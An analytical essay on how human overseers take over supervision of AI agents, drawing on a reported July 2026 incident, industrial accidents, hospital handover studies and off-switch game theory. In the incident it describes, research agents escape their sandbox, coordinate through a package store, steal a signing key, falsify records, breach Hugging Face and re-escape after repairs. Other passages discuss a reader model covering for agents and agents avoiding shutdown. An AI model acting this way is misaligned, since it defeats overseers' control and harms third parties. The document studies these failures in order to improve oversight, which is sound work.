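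*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from a later and fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups over four and a half days. Hugging Face recovered part of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, and matched them with records from its own systems. The 17,600 actions are those it could recover, and the quoted summary includes no estimate of how many it missed. Hugging Face also had no message board to sample from.

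Hugging Face's account of what happened on its own systems is probably reliable, because two separate sets of records support it. Its account of the motive is weaker. It believed that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the solutions to a test. METR's readers, who could see the agents' reasoning, classified 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to separate. Still, nobody could have made this distinction using the commands alone. It matters because a company that expects agents to steal answers may protect different files from one that expects them to study the scorer.

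### Whether the reader is independent of the agent

GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of METR's reading, was also one of the two models under investigation. It powered about 5% of the agents involved, and an internal research model powered nearly all the rest. METR didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew was unwanted, and METR worried that reading about this might make it more inclined to cover for them.

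A reader can also miss errors without any deliberate deception, because a model that made a mistake as an agent may make the same mistake as a reader. If the migration agent wrongly believed that matching record counts prove the copy is good, a reader running on the same model may well accept those counts as proof too.

The colleague can reduce this risk by using a second reader from another developer. Comparing the two also gives a rough idea of how much both have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If reader A finds n_A real problems, reader B finds n_B, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

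N ≈ n_A × n_B / m

If reader A finds 12 problems, reader B finds 10, and 8 of those problems are on both lists, the estimated total is 15. Together the readers have found 14 different problems, so about one is probably still missing.

The formula assumes that A's chance of finding a problem doesn't depend on whether B found it. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text and may overlook the same things. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If both readers accept the agent's description of the cleanup as routine, the colleague can't learn from their agreement which files the script will delete.

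## What happens when overseers act on an incomplete picture

At some point the colleague has to stop reading and act on an incomplete picture of the migration run. Most of the missing information wouldn't change the decision, but overseers often learn only afterwards which parts would have. Investigators have reconstructed several such cases in detail, including the weeks in which OpenAI's staff dealt with the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

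### Four kinds of gap

An overseer's picture can lack an action, a link between actions, an intention, or an effect somewhere else:

| What is missing | In the migration run | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| An action | The engineer repaired database 12 by hand | Letting the agent copy over the repair |
| A link between actions | The colleague knows about Monday's setup script and tonight's cleanup, but not that the script scheduled the cleanup | Taking the cleanup for an old routine of the host's |
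| An intention | The agent deleted some replicas, and nobody knows why | Guessing wrongly what it will delete next |
| An effect elsewhere | One of customer 17's programs still writes orders to the old host | Declaring customer 17 finished |

Reading more can reveal a missing action, provided some record of it exists. It may not reveal a missing link between two events, because the overseer may already know about both without having connected them. A missing link is hard to notice because the overseer already has all the facts. Real cases usually involve more than one kind of gap.

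### How OpenAI responded, from June 27 to July 20

The agents in the July 2026 incident were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one particular flaw. They had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a store that OpenAI ran inside its research network. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these tasks were a major reason agents probed their surroundings. In May, agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving notes for each other in the store. Around May 26, one internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board and noticed some forbidden internet access.

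On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted responders to agents scanning the research network. The responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the store as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

That advice probably looked more reasonable then than it does now, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan things. But it didn't take into account that agents had gained administrator rights over the store the evening before and created two administrator accounts. According to OpenAI, responders found evidence of such a compromise only on July 5.

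The overseers probably didn't know what the agents intended either, since OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding, not on research runs like this one. OpenAI now says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents were often explicit in their reasoning, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

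Late on July 4, the agents' activity crashed the store. On July 5, responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that someone had administrator-level control. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. About five and a half hours after they opened the incident, a rebuilt store was running with the known weak points blocked. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed.

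As a server repair, this was quick and fairly thorough. However, OpenAI writes that the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or the significance of agents communicating with each other. Responders in the same company had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI doesn't explain why this information didn't reach the leaders, and is still reviewing its processes. The leaders therefore treated a compromised server as the problem. If they had linked it to the June 27 scan and the board, they might have seen a group of agents working together to get out.

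Testing resumed on July 7. The unsolvable tasks were still in the test, and the research model behind most of the activity had done part of its training while the old board and the illicit internet access existed. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new board.

METR found that the agent that started the busiest board later that night didn't know agents had set up another board hours earlier. It came up with the idea without reading any old messages. The model's learned habits are part of a run's state, and the new server didn't change them.

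Between July 11 and 13, without OpenAI's knowledge, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the programs that process its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but doesn't know which one. Anyone watching only the level of activity could have taken the sudden drop as a sign that somebody had the problem under control.

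Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. This is the clearest example of overseers missing an effect elsewhere, because OpenAI's own agents had caused the damage in Hugging Face's systems.

### The key that earlier agents left behind

On July 19 at 12:03 UTC, the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package store. Agents in a new run, using a different internal model, had found material left by earlier agents in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The material included the means to recover the store's signing key, which agents had stolen on July 13.

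A stolen signing key is more dangerous to leave unchanged than a stolen password. When someone logs in, the store issues a token, or digital pass, signed with the key, and then accepts any token with a valid signature. Revoking one token leaves the others working, and anyone with the key can make new ones, including administrator tokens, so deleting a suspicious account does little. The responders have to replace the key, which invalidates every token signed with the old one. OpenAI had revoked credentials on July 5, but the theft came eight days later and nobody had noticed it.

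All of this could have happened even if the agents that stole the key were no longer running. The same could happen on a small scale in the migration run. Suppose the agent created an access key for a subagent on Tuesday and saved it in a notes file. The subagent finished on Wednesday, but the key still works, and the next session will read the notes. A list of running agents won't include the key, so the colleague has to check separately which keys exist and who can read them.

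OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents tampered with the tool, but an overseer in this position can't assume it is still trustworthy just because it worked earlier.

On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. In files from an outside storage account, they found passwords and keys belonging to Hugging Face users and systems, so they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. While responding to its own break-in, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had come across the name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. In *Now we have a timeline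 of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the break-in through this routine request.

The two companies had held matching evidence for days. It was connected through a few exact identifiers (two credentials, a server name and an account name), which are much easier to match than descriptions of an attack. An overseer who suspects that an agent has affected another organisation should probably send a list of such identifiers before explaining what happened.

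Stopping everything also took several attempts. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. On July 29, they found and stopped another version of the model, which had been running with little traffic.

### Preserved or erased

The accounts differ on what happened to the messages on the first board. OpenAI writes that it preserved the compromised store's storage on July 5. METR writes that the switch to a new store erased all the messages, citing an assurance from OpenAI. Willison, working from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, also lists the messages as deleted.

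These accounts may well be compatible if the agents lost access to the messages while OpenAI kept an offline copy. OpenAI quotes a note that an agent posted on May 12, so some record of the first board survived, either in an offline copy or in a transcript. But METR saw only one transcript from before the switch. For the ten days from June 26 to July 6, METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

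A new overseer who hears that a predecessor "preserved the evidence" should therefore ask where the copy is and who can read it. In the migration run, the harness may have archived Tuesday's transcript on a server whose password only the engineer had.

### Removing the wrong code at Knight Capital

OpenAI's responders fixed something that was broken but left other causes in place, while staff at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, removed something that worked.

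The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the SEC, the US financial regulator. Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight began installing code for a new kind of order on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one. All eight had held old code that Knight hadn't used since 2003, which the update was supposed to remove. The new code relied on a marker, or flag, in each order that had once switched on the old code.

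When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server received orders with the flag and ran the old code. That code used to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that kept count, and nobody had tested the code since. As a result, the server kept sending orders after it should have stopped.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. The new code was the obvious suspect, and in one of their attempts they removed it from the seven servers where it was working:

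| | Seven updated servers | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempted fix | New code handles flagged orders correctly | Old code sends endless orders |
| After the attempted fix | Old code sends endless orders | Old code sends endless orders |

If the system spread its orders evenly, the attempted fix raised the share that went wrong from one in eight to all of them. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and it eventually lost over $460 million. The SEC gives no figure for how much of the loss the attempted fix caused.

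Returning to the last version that worked is a standard and usually sensible response to a bad update. It failed here because the staff didn't know about an omission that had left one server different from the others. They also didn't know that the flag now in the orders would activate the old code. The earlier version of the software had been safe only because earlier orders didn't carry that flag.

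The colleague could make a similar mistake tonight. After finding one bad copy, they might point all 31 customers back to the old host to be safe, since everything worked there last week. The two o'clock cleanup might then delete the databases that the customers had just started using again.

Knight also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old code in an error message. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff didn't generally read them, and nobody used them to diagnose the fault, even after the market opened. The SEC also found that Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

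### A missing valve on Piper Alpha

On Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, the gap arose at a change of shift. At about 21:45 on July 6, 1988, one of two pumps that moved liquefied gas stopped, and the night shift couldn't restart it. The other pump, pump A, was out of service for maintenance, but the operators knew the work hadn't started. Macleod and Richardson point out in *Piper Alpha* that it was not unreasonable for the operators to consider using it.

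The operators didn't know that another team had removed pump A's safety valve that day for testing and had fitted a metal plate over the opening without fully tightening it. The plate was on another floor, about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres away. When they started the pump, gas condensate leaked past the plate and exploded. The explosions and fires that followed killed 167 people. Most of the physical evidence sank, so the public inquiry could only call this leak the most likely cause.

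Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, blames poor communication at the shift handover and faults in the permit system, under which each maintenance job needed a written permit. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of his report, describes how the information got lost:

1. The pump and the valve had separate permits, and neither mentioned the other.
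2. The team working on the valve didn't finish by the end of the day. Its supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators.
3. At the handover, the two shifts discussed the pump but not the valve. No one had written about the valve in the control room or maintenance logs.
4. When the working pump failed, the control room knew only about the permit for the pump repair.

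The operators might not have found the valve permit even if they had searched for it. Macleod and Richardson say the safety office kept suspended permits and filed them by trade, not by location. To find out what was wrong with pump A, an operator would have had to guess which trades had worked on it.

An agent's records can have the same fault. A harness may sort its entries by tool, subagent or time, while the colleague wants to find all unfinished work that affects database 17. A list of open work is much safer if each item names what it affects and links to any other items that affect the same thing.

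The system had also failed the previous September, when a worker died in an accident that involved a job without the right permit and a lack of information from the day shift. Cullen notes that the company's inquiry into the death never examined the quality of handovers. Information about current work was evidently patchy across the platform. Rae, a worker whose recollections the National Academies published, hadn't known that anyone was recertifying safety valves, a job for which the platform normally shut down.

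The managers of the neighbouring platforms also knew that night that Piper Alpha had a problem, but not how serious it was. They assumed someone would tell them if they needed to shut down, but the explosion had cut off Piper Alpha's communications. Two platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept pumping oil for between 40 minutes and an hour. Some of it flowed back to Piper Alpha and fed a fire under the gas pipelines until they burst. Macleod and Richardson think stopping the oil earlier would probably have made a difference.

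The managers treated the absence of an order as information, although the accident had made it impossible to give one. The colleague should avoid the same mistake with a subagent that has reported no errors, since the subagent may have lost its connection to the main agent.

### A newcomer at Three Mile Island

Someone who arrives late can also see what everyone else has missed. On March 28, 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. An indicator light in the control room went out when the controls signaled the valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, though the light didn't measure its position. They also concluded from another instrument that the system contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

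More than two hours later, Brian Mehler, a supervisor due to take over on the next shift, arrived in the control room. The pressure in the reactor was oddly low, so Mehler had the operators close a second valve behind the relief valve. The leak stopped, and the pressure began to rise. John Kemeny's presidential commission on the accident reported in 1979.

Mehler knew less about the night's events than the operators did, but he had not spent two hours acting on the belief that the valve was closed. That belief had made it easy for the operators to dismiss other evidence. For example, the pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had leaked slightly for weeks, so they were used to high readings.

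People who have committed to an explanation can talk themselves out of very strong evidence. Cullen gives the example of Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. A pressure test showed that the well was not sealed. The crew had assumed it was sealed, and they kept running tests and proposing explanations until they had convinced themselves that it was.

Three Mile Island is only one case, and a partial success. The reactor core was already seriously damaged by the time the second valve closed, and the plant's staff took many more hours to restore stable cooling. Even so, it is a good reason for the colleague to look at the two hosts before reading the agent's explanation of them. In a handover, the colleague also inherits the engineer's old assumptions, and some of them may be wrong.

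### Structured handovers in hospitals

These accidents show how a handover can fail, but not how often, or whether a better one would help. Hospitals have tested that. The best-known method is I-PASS, a fixed order for passing on information about a patient. The letters stand for its five parts, which would also have worked for the engineer's handover on Friday:

| Part | In a hospital | In the migration run |
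|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable, needs watching, or unstable | Running normally, but with a possible deletion on Saturday night |
| Patient summary | Diagnosis, events so far, treatment | 40 databases, how the agent checks them, repairs made by hand |
| Action list | What to do, by when, and who does it | Read the cleanup script before two o'clock |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What may go wrong and what to do then | If a copy is bad, keep the old database and stop the switch |
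| Synthesis by receiver | The new doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | The colleague repeats them to the engineer |

The engineer's one-line note contained a little of the summary and an expected finishing date.

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,740 admissions to nine North American children's hospitals before and after their trainee doctors learned the I-PASS handover method. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Injuries from preventable errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

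This was a before-and-after study without randomly chosen control hospitals, so something else that improved in the meantime may explain the results. Harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which counts against that explanation, since one would expect this if better communication caused the improvement and the patients were about as ill as before. However, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals also introduced training, observation and feedback with the five-part format, so the study can't show how much the format alone achieved.

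Parent and colleagues (2018) found a more modest benefit in a trial that introduced a version of I-PASS to eight intensive care units in random order. Clinicians less often reported that a poor handover had left them unprepared, but patients didn't leave intensive care or come off ventilators measurably sooner. Structured handovers probably transfer more information, but this changes the outcome only when the missing information would have mattered, and in many handovers it wouldn't have.

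### How long it takes to understand a situation

Takeovers happen faster in partly automated cars. The car drives itself while the driver does something else, until it signals that the driver has to take control. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of them in simulators, and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to respond.

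Drivers who aren't under time pressure take longer to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let drivers in a simulator choose when to take over after the signal, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after resuming control.

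A driver can therefore have control of a car for half a minute before driving it normally. Steering is only indirect evidence of what a driver is aware of. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested awareness more directly in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and say how fast each was moving relative to their own. People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but extra time hardly helped beyond about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

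It seems natural that people learn where things are before they learn how things are changing, because judging speed takes more than one look. The same probably applies to supervising an agent. The colleague can see within minutes that 31 databases are done and two are in progress, but needs at least two readings, some time apart, to tell whether the agent is speeding up, repeating itself or slowly filling a disk.

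The times from the driving studies don't apply directly to supervising an agent. Drivers can see most of what they need through the windscreen and already know where they are going, whereas the colleague's information is spread across two hosts, several transcripts and the memory of someone who has left. No comparable experiment has established how many hours an overseer needs for a six-day run. But the studies do suggest that accepting responsibility is a poor measure of readiness. If a company records only when the colleague clicked "take over", which is equivalent to a driver's first three seconds, it has no record of when the colleague was ready to supervise.

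### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful parallel is with Piper Alpha and I-PASS. Unfinished and exceptional items tend to get lost in handovers, and a fixed list makes them harder to forget. This is true whether the work is a pump repair, a patient's treatment or a database migration.

The hospital practice of repeating the main points back is harder to apply to an agent. The outgoing doctor can correct mistakes in the new doctor's summary, but the agent can only compare the colleague's summary with its own working context. An instruction that compaction dropped on Tuesday will be missing from both, so the agent may confirm that the summary is correct. It would be better to ask the engineer, who no longer works there but may still be reachable by phone.

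Mehler helped at Three Mile Island because he had not spent the night working under the crew's assumptions. A new session of the same AI model doesn't bring the same benefit, because it starts with the old session's notes and has the same habits. On July 8, fresh agents behind a rebuilt server resumed much the same conduct as their predecessors. This is another reason to choose a different model if an AI takes over the supervision.

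Unlike a pump, an agent can also respond to a repair by looking for a way around it. After OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used, agents found others within two days. A failed attempt after a repair, such as the three on July 6, is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a machine. Agents in that incident also falsified some of their own records, so if the overseer's picture has a gap, an agent may have created it. Most agents are doing ordinary work and have no reason to resist a repair, but an overseer who has just taken over may not yet know whether this agent is one of them.

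An important difference from Piper Alpha is that AI agents leave more evidence. Nobody could recover the thoughts of Piper Alpha's night shift, so the inquiry had to piece together its account largely from witnesses. After the July 2026 attack, investigators had the agents' own reasoning to work from. But that work took OpenAI and METR weeks, after the attack was over, whereas the colleague has only until the cleanup runs at two o'clock.

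## Deciding when and how to intervene

The colleague can spend the hours before the cleanup reading, or can stop the migration now and read afterwards.

### Stop first or reconstruct first

The argument for stopping first has four premises:

1. The agent may be doing harm at this moment, and the harm may grow while the overseer reads.
2. Some harm, such as the loss of a backup, is permanent.
3. The overseer can restart a stopped agent, so a needless stop costs only a little time.
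4. The records will still be there after the stop.

The argument for reconstructing first starts elsewhere:

1. Most agents are doing ordinary work when they change hands, so most stops prevent nothing.
2. A stop can do harm of its own. Stopping everything now would leave databases 32 and 33 half copied.
3. A careless stop destroys evidence, because part of the state exists only in a running machine's memory.
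4. A stop can miss the danger. The cleanup will run at two o'clock even if the agent is off.

Much of this disagreement is about what a stop disrupts and destroys, which depends on how the overseer does it. *Incident Response*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, describes powering off a machine to limit the damage as the most common mistake in the field. Powering off wipes the running processes, the network connections and any encryption keys in memory. The notes recommend disconnecting the machine from the network, copying the most short-lived data and only then removing the intruder. Disconnecting the machine stops most of the harm while leaving it running, but it would also break the connection that database 33 is using.

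Visual Studio Code's guidance is to take the least disruptive action that will work, except in emergencies. If an agent's next step would destroy something, put a change into live use, leak private data or alter an outside system, the user should stop the agent first and investigate afterwards. Taken literally, this rule would require the colleague to stop the migration at once, because the agent's whole job is to alter outside systems. The rule suits a user who has been present from the start and can recognize a change that nobody asked for.

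The US standards agency NIST has criteria for choosing a response. According to The Art of Service's compliance guide *NIST SP 800-61*, they include the possible damage, the need to preserve evidence, the need to keep services available, the time and resources required, and how complete and lasting the solution is. These criteria can conflict, and then the overseer has to weigh them.

### What an hour of reading is worth

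Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is harmful. Stopping it causes a loss of 10 either way. Letting it run causes no loss if it is harmless and a loss of 100 if it is harmful. The overseer could find out which it is by reading for an hour, but a harmful agent would cause a loss of 15 in that hour before the overseer stopped it.

| Choice | Cost if harmless (80%) | Cost if harmful (20%) | Expected cost |
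|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Let it run | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Read for an hour, then decide | 0 | 15 + 10 = 25 | 5 |

An overseer who can't read first should stop the agent, which has an expected loss of 10. Reading first halves that to 5. Learning the answer instantly would reduce the expected loss to 0.2 × 10 = 2, a benefit of 8, but the delay from reading adds 0.2 × 15 = 3.

Whether to read first or stop the agent at once depends on how fast the harm grows and how suspicious the overseer is initially. If a harmful agent does h of damage during the hour, the expected loss from reading first is 0.2 × (10 + h), which exceeds the loss of 10 from stopping at once when h is more than 40. If the probability of harm is p instead of 0.2, the expected loss from reading first is 25p, so stopping at once is better when p is above 40%.

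Reading may also fail to settle the question. Suppose the overseer misses a share m of harmful agents and lets them run, at a cost of 100 each, including the damage from the first hour. The expected cost is then

0.2 × [(1 − m) × 25 + m × 100] = 5 + 15m

This exceeds 10 when m is more than one third. (If the first hour's 15 is added to the 100, the threshold is 5/18, or about 28%.) False alarms matter less, because wrongly stopping a share f of harmless agents after reading adds only 8f. An overseer who never missed a harmful agent could therefore stop more than 60% of the harmless ones and still do better than by stopping them all.

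A careless reader would struggle to stay within the limit of one third. Smyth and colleagues found that agents falsely claiming a full review had missed 58% of the planted defects. At that rate, reading first would cost about 13.7, and the overseer would do better to stop the agent without reading first.

The calculation uses invented numbers and doesn't count the time spent reading. It also assumes that harm builds up gradually, whereas the cleanup would do its harm all at once. The colleague loses almost nothing by reading about the cleanup until two o'clock, but after that the reading may be useless. On this calculation, reading is therefore better, provided the colleague sets a fixed time to act even if the question is still open.

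The overseer can often do better than any option in the table by blocking the agent's outside effects for the hour. If this hold costs 1 and prevents the damage of 15, the expected cost falls to 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. The hold is worthwhile whenever its own cost is below 3. It gives advocates of stopping first most of what they want, since nothing permanent happens while the overseer reads and decides whether to stop the agent fully.

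### What theory says about deferring to an overseer

The calculation assumes that the agent will accept being stopped and that the overseer is the right one to decide. Neither is obvious when the agent has worked on the migration for six days and the overseer arrived this afternoon.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the simplest case. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The model assumes that the robot wants to maximize the human's payoff but is unsure what U is. It also assumes that the human knows U and chooses rationally, that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, and that the game has one round.

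Under these assumptions, waiting is never worse than the alternatives:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot thinks the action's value, U, is +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 8 on average, because the human will block the action in the bad case. The human's decision gives the robot information, just as an hour of reading gives an overseer information. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by waiting.

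This result is weaker when the human makes mistakes. If the human in the example chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 14e, which is less than 2 once e exceeds about 43%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

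A robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from, so designers should not simply make robots very unsure of themselves. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot has other sources, as an agent with six days of notes does, it may have a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

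The assumption that the human knows U also fails for the colleague. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation. It still assumes that both sides share a goal and know the rules, that the human is rational, that asking questions carries no penalty, and that there is only one round.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

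| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = +1. The AI can raise this to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = +7/4 by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking. So even an AI with exactly the right goal, working for a perfectly rational human, sometimes does best by acting without asking.

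The AI can always defer without loss if the human sees everything it sees, and it never needs to defer if it sees everything the human sees. Between these extremes, better information can reduce deference. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best AI always asks a human who can read only the first digit of the version number. When the human can read the whole version number, the best AI runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

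Messages have a similar effect. An AI that can tell the human everything it has seen can always defer. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can change the best policy from always asking to almost never asking. Extra information and extra messages never lower the payoff if both sides play optimally, but extra information can lower it if the human ignores what the AI's decision to ask implies.

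In the file example, the human needs to know that the AI asks only about modern code. A new overseer won't know which steps the agent usually refers to its overseer, and so can't tell what it means when the agent doesn't ask. Suppose the human who knows the version is replaced by one who doesn't. If the AI keeps the same policy, the successor can only guess how to respond when the AI asks, and the expected payoff falls from 1.75 to 0.5. Garber and colleagues leave open how often their more surprising examples occur in practice. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that an agent will ask more often because it has a new status channel.

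Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, assume neither a rational human nor an agent with the right goals. They define three properties that together make a shutdown order protect the human:

- Obedience: whenever the human orders a shutdown, the agent and its subagents shut down.
- Vigilance: the human orders a shutdown whenever the available information makes it better, on average, than letting the agent continue.
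- Caution: shutting down has an expected value of at least 0 for the human, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

The proof has two cases. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, the vigilant human orders a shutdown and the obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. On average, the human therefore gets at least the value of a shutdown, and caution guarantees that this value is not negative.

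An obedient agent that lacks caution could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the migration agent were the only one that could finish migrating database 33, the overseer might be right to leave it running even if it was doing damage elsewhere.

In this model, information reduces the number of unnecessary stops but doesn't affect whether the agent obeys. Someone who knows nothing about an agent can be vigilant by always ordering a shutdown. Knowing what the agent will do next lets them order one only when it is needed. Messages from the agent help if they are honest. According to Carey and Everitt, a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't deceive or withhold information to avoid a shutdown.

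The three properties describe an agent together with a particular human, so a takeover can change them. The engineer might have spotted a dangerous cleanup and stopped it. If the colleague wouldn't, an agent that was safe under the engineer on Friday is unsafe on Saturday, even though the agent hasn't changed.

None of these results predicts how the migration agent will react to a stop. The two off-switch models describe an agent that maximizes its overseer's payoff, and nobody has shown that a language-model agent does this. *Human Control* requires vigilance with certainty, and the only method it proves sufficient needs a correct account of what the human values, which no overseer can supply. The models are more useful for showing which conditions a change of overseer can break. In particular, the colleague should find out whether a shutdown order would reach both subagents and whether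 the company could finish the work without the agent.

### Interventions in order of reversibility

When an overseer isn't sure what is wrong, it makes sense to begin with whatever is easiest to undo:

| Intervention | How to undo it | What to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Nothing to undo | Whether the account really can't change anything |
| Narrower credentials | Grant the permissions again | Which running jobs use them, and whether other working copies exist |
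| Holding new side effects | Release the held actions | Every route by which the agent can act, and which actions have a deadline |
| Pausing | Resume, with some information out of date | What will expire, or run without the agent, in the meantime |
| Rollback | Restore a copy of the present state, if there is one | What has happened outside the snapshot since it was made |
| Termination | Start a new session from the records | What exists only in memory, what will keep running, and who will finish the work |

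The order is only a default. A five-second pause is easier to undo than the loss of a password that nobody can reissue until Monday. A reversible intervention can still do damage. If the customers' applications use the agent's account to log in to the new host, narrowing that account's permissions could disconnect 31 customers at once.

The names of controls can also be misleading. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* describes the controls in Inspect, software for testing AI agents. An operator can attach to a running agent, send a message that arrives at the start of its next turn, interrupt the turn, cancel a single tool call or end the whole run. In an "observe-only" session, the operator can't send messages but can still cancel a tool call or the whole run, so a new overseer who wants to avoid doing either by accident needs an account with fewer permissions.

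When the operator interrupts a turn, Inspect marks every unfinished tool call "cancelled" so that each call in the transcript has a result. A later reader could easily take this to mean that nothing happened, when the outcome is unknown. Inspect does label the operator's messages and interruptions in its log, so the next overseer can tell them apart from the agent's own decisions.

In Visual Studio Code, a user can stop an agent at once or steer it, which lets the current tool call finish. Neither undoes what the agent has already done. But if the user edits an earlier request and resends it, the editor reverts the file changes from that request and all later ones, which may be more than the user expects. A new overseer who reworded Monday's instructions could remove a week of file changes. The editor's ordinary undo, by contrast, misses changes that the agent made through terminal commands.

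The overseer should also decide in advance how to lift the restrictions. On July 20, OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test and initially cut off outbound network access for every workload in that research environment. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. OpenAI now lets work resume one workload at a time, with limits on network access and additional monitoring and review. The overseer can do the same on a smaller scale by writing down each permission they remove and the check that would justify restoring it.

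### Transferring the right to command

All three models have a single human in charge, but a takeover can easily leave two. If the harness accepts orders from anyone with a valid login, the colleague becomes a second overseer and the engineer remains one. Some tools don't require a login. Inspect's control server has no built-in authentication, and UK AISI warns that anyone who can reach its network port can direct the agent.

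Suppose the engineer used her phone to approve a deletion on Friday evening, but the message got stuck in a queue. At five o'clock on Saturday, the colleague tells the agent to delete nothing, and five minutes later the approval arrives. Neither person made a mistake or can see the conflict, but if the harness passes messages on in the order it receives them, the agent's latest instruction now comes from someone who no longer works there.

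A lease solves part of the problem by giving one person at a time a temporary right to command. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the mechanism for shared files. A workstation with a ten-second lease on a file could rely on its own copy, and the server delayed any change until the workstation approved it or the lease ran out. A crashed workstation could therefore hold up the others for only a few seconds.

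A company could issue 15-minute leases on command of an agent, which the overseer's console renews automatically. If the colleague's laptop fails, someone else can take over within about 15 minutes. Shorter leases make this faster but need more frequent renewal. The holder also has to stop giving orders slightly early:

usable time = length of lease − delivery and processing time − allowance for clock differences

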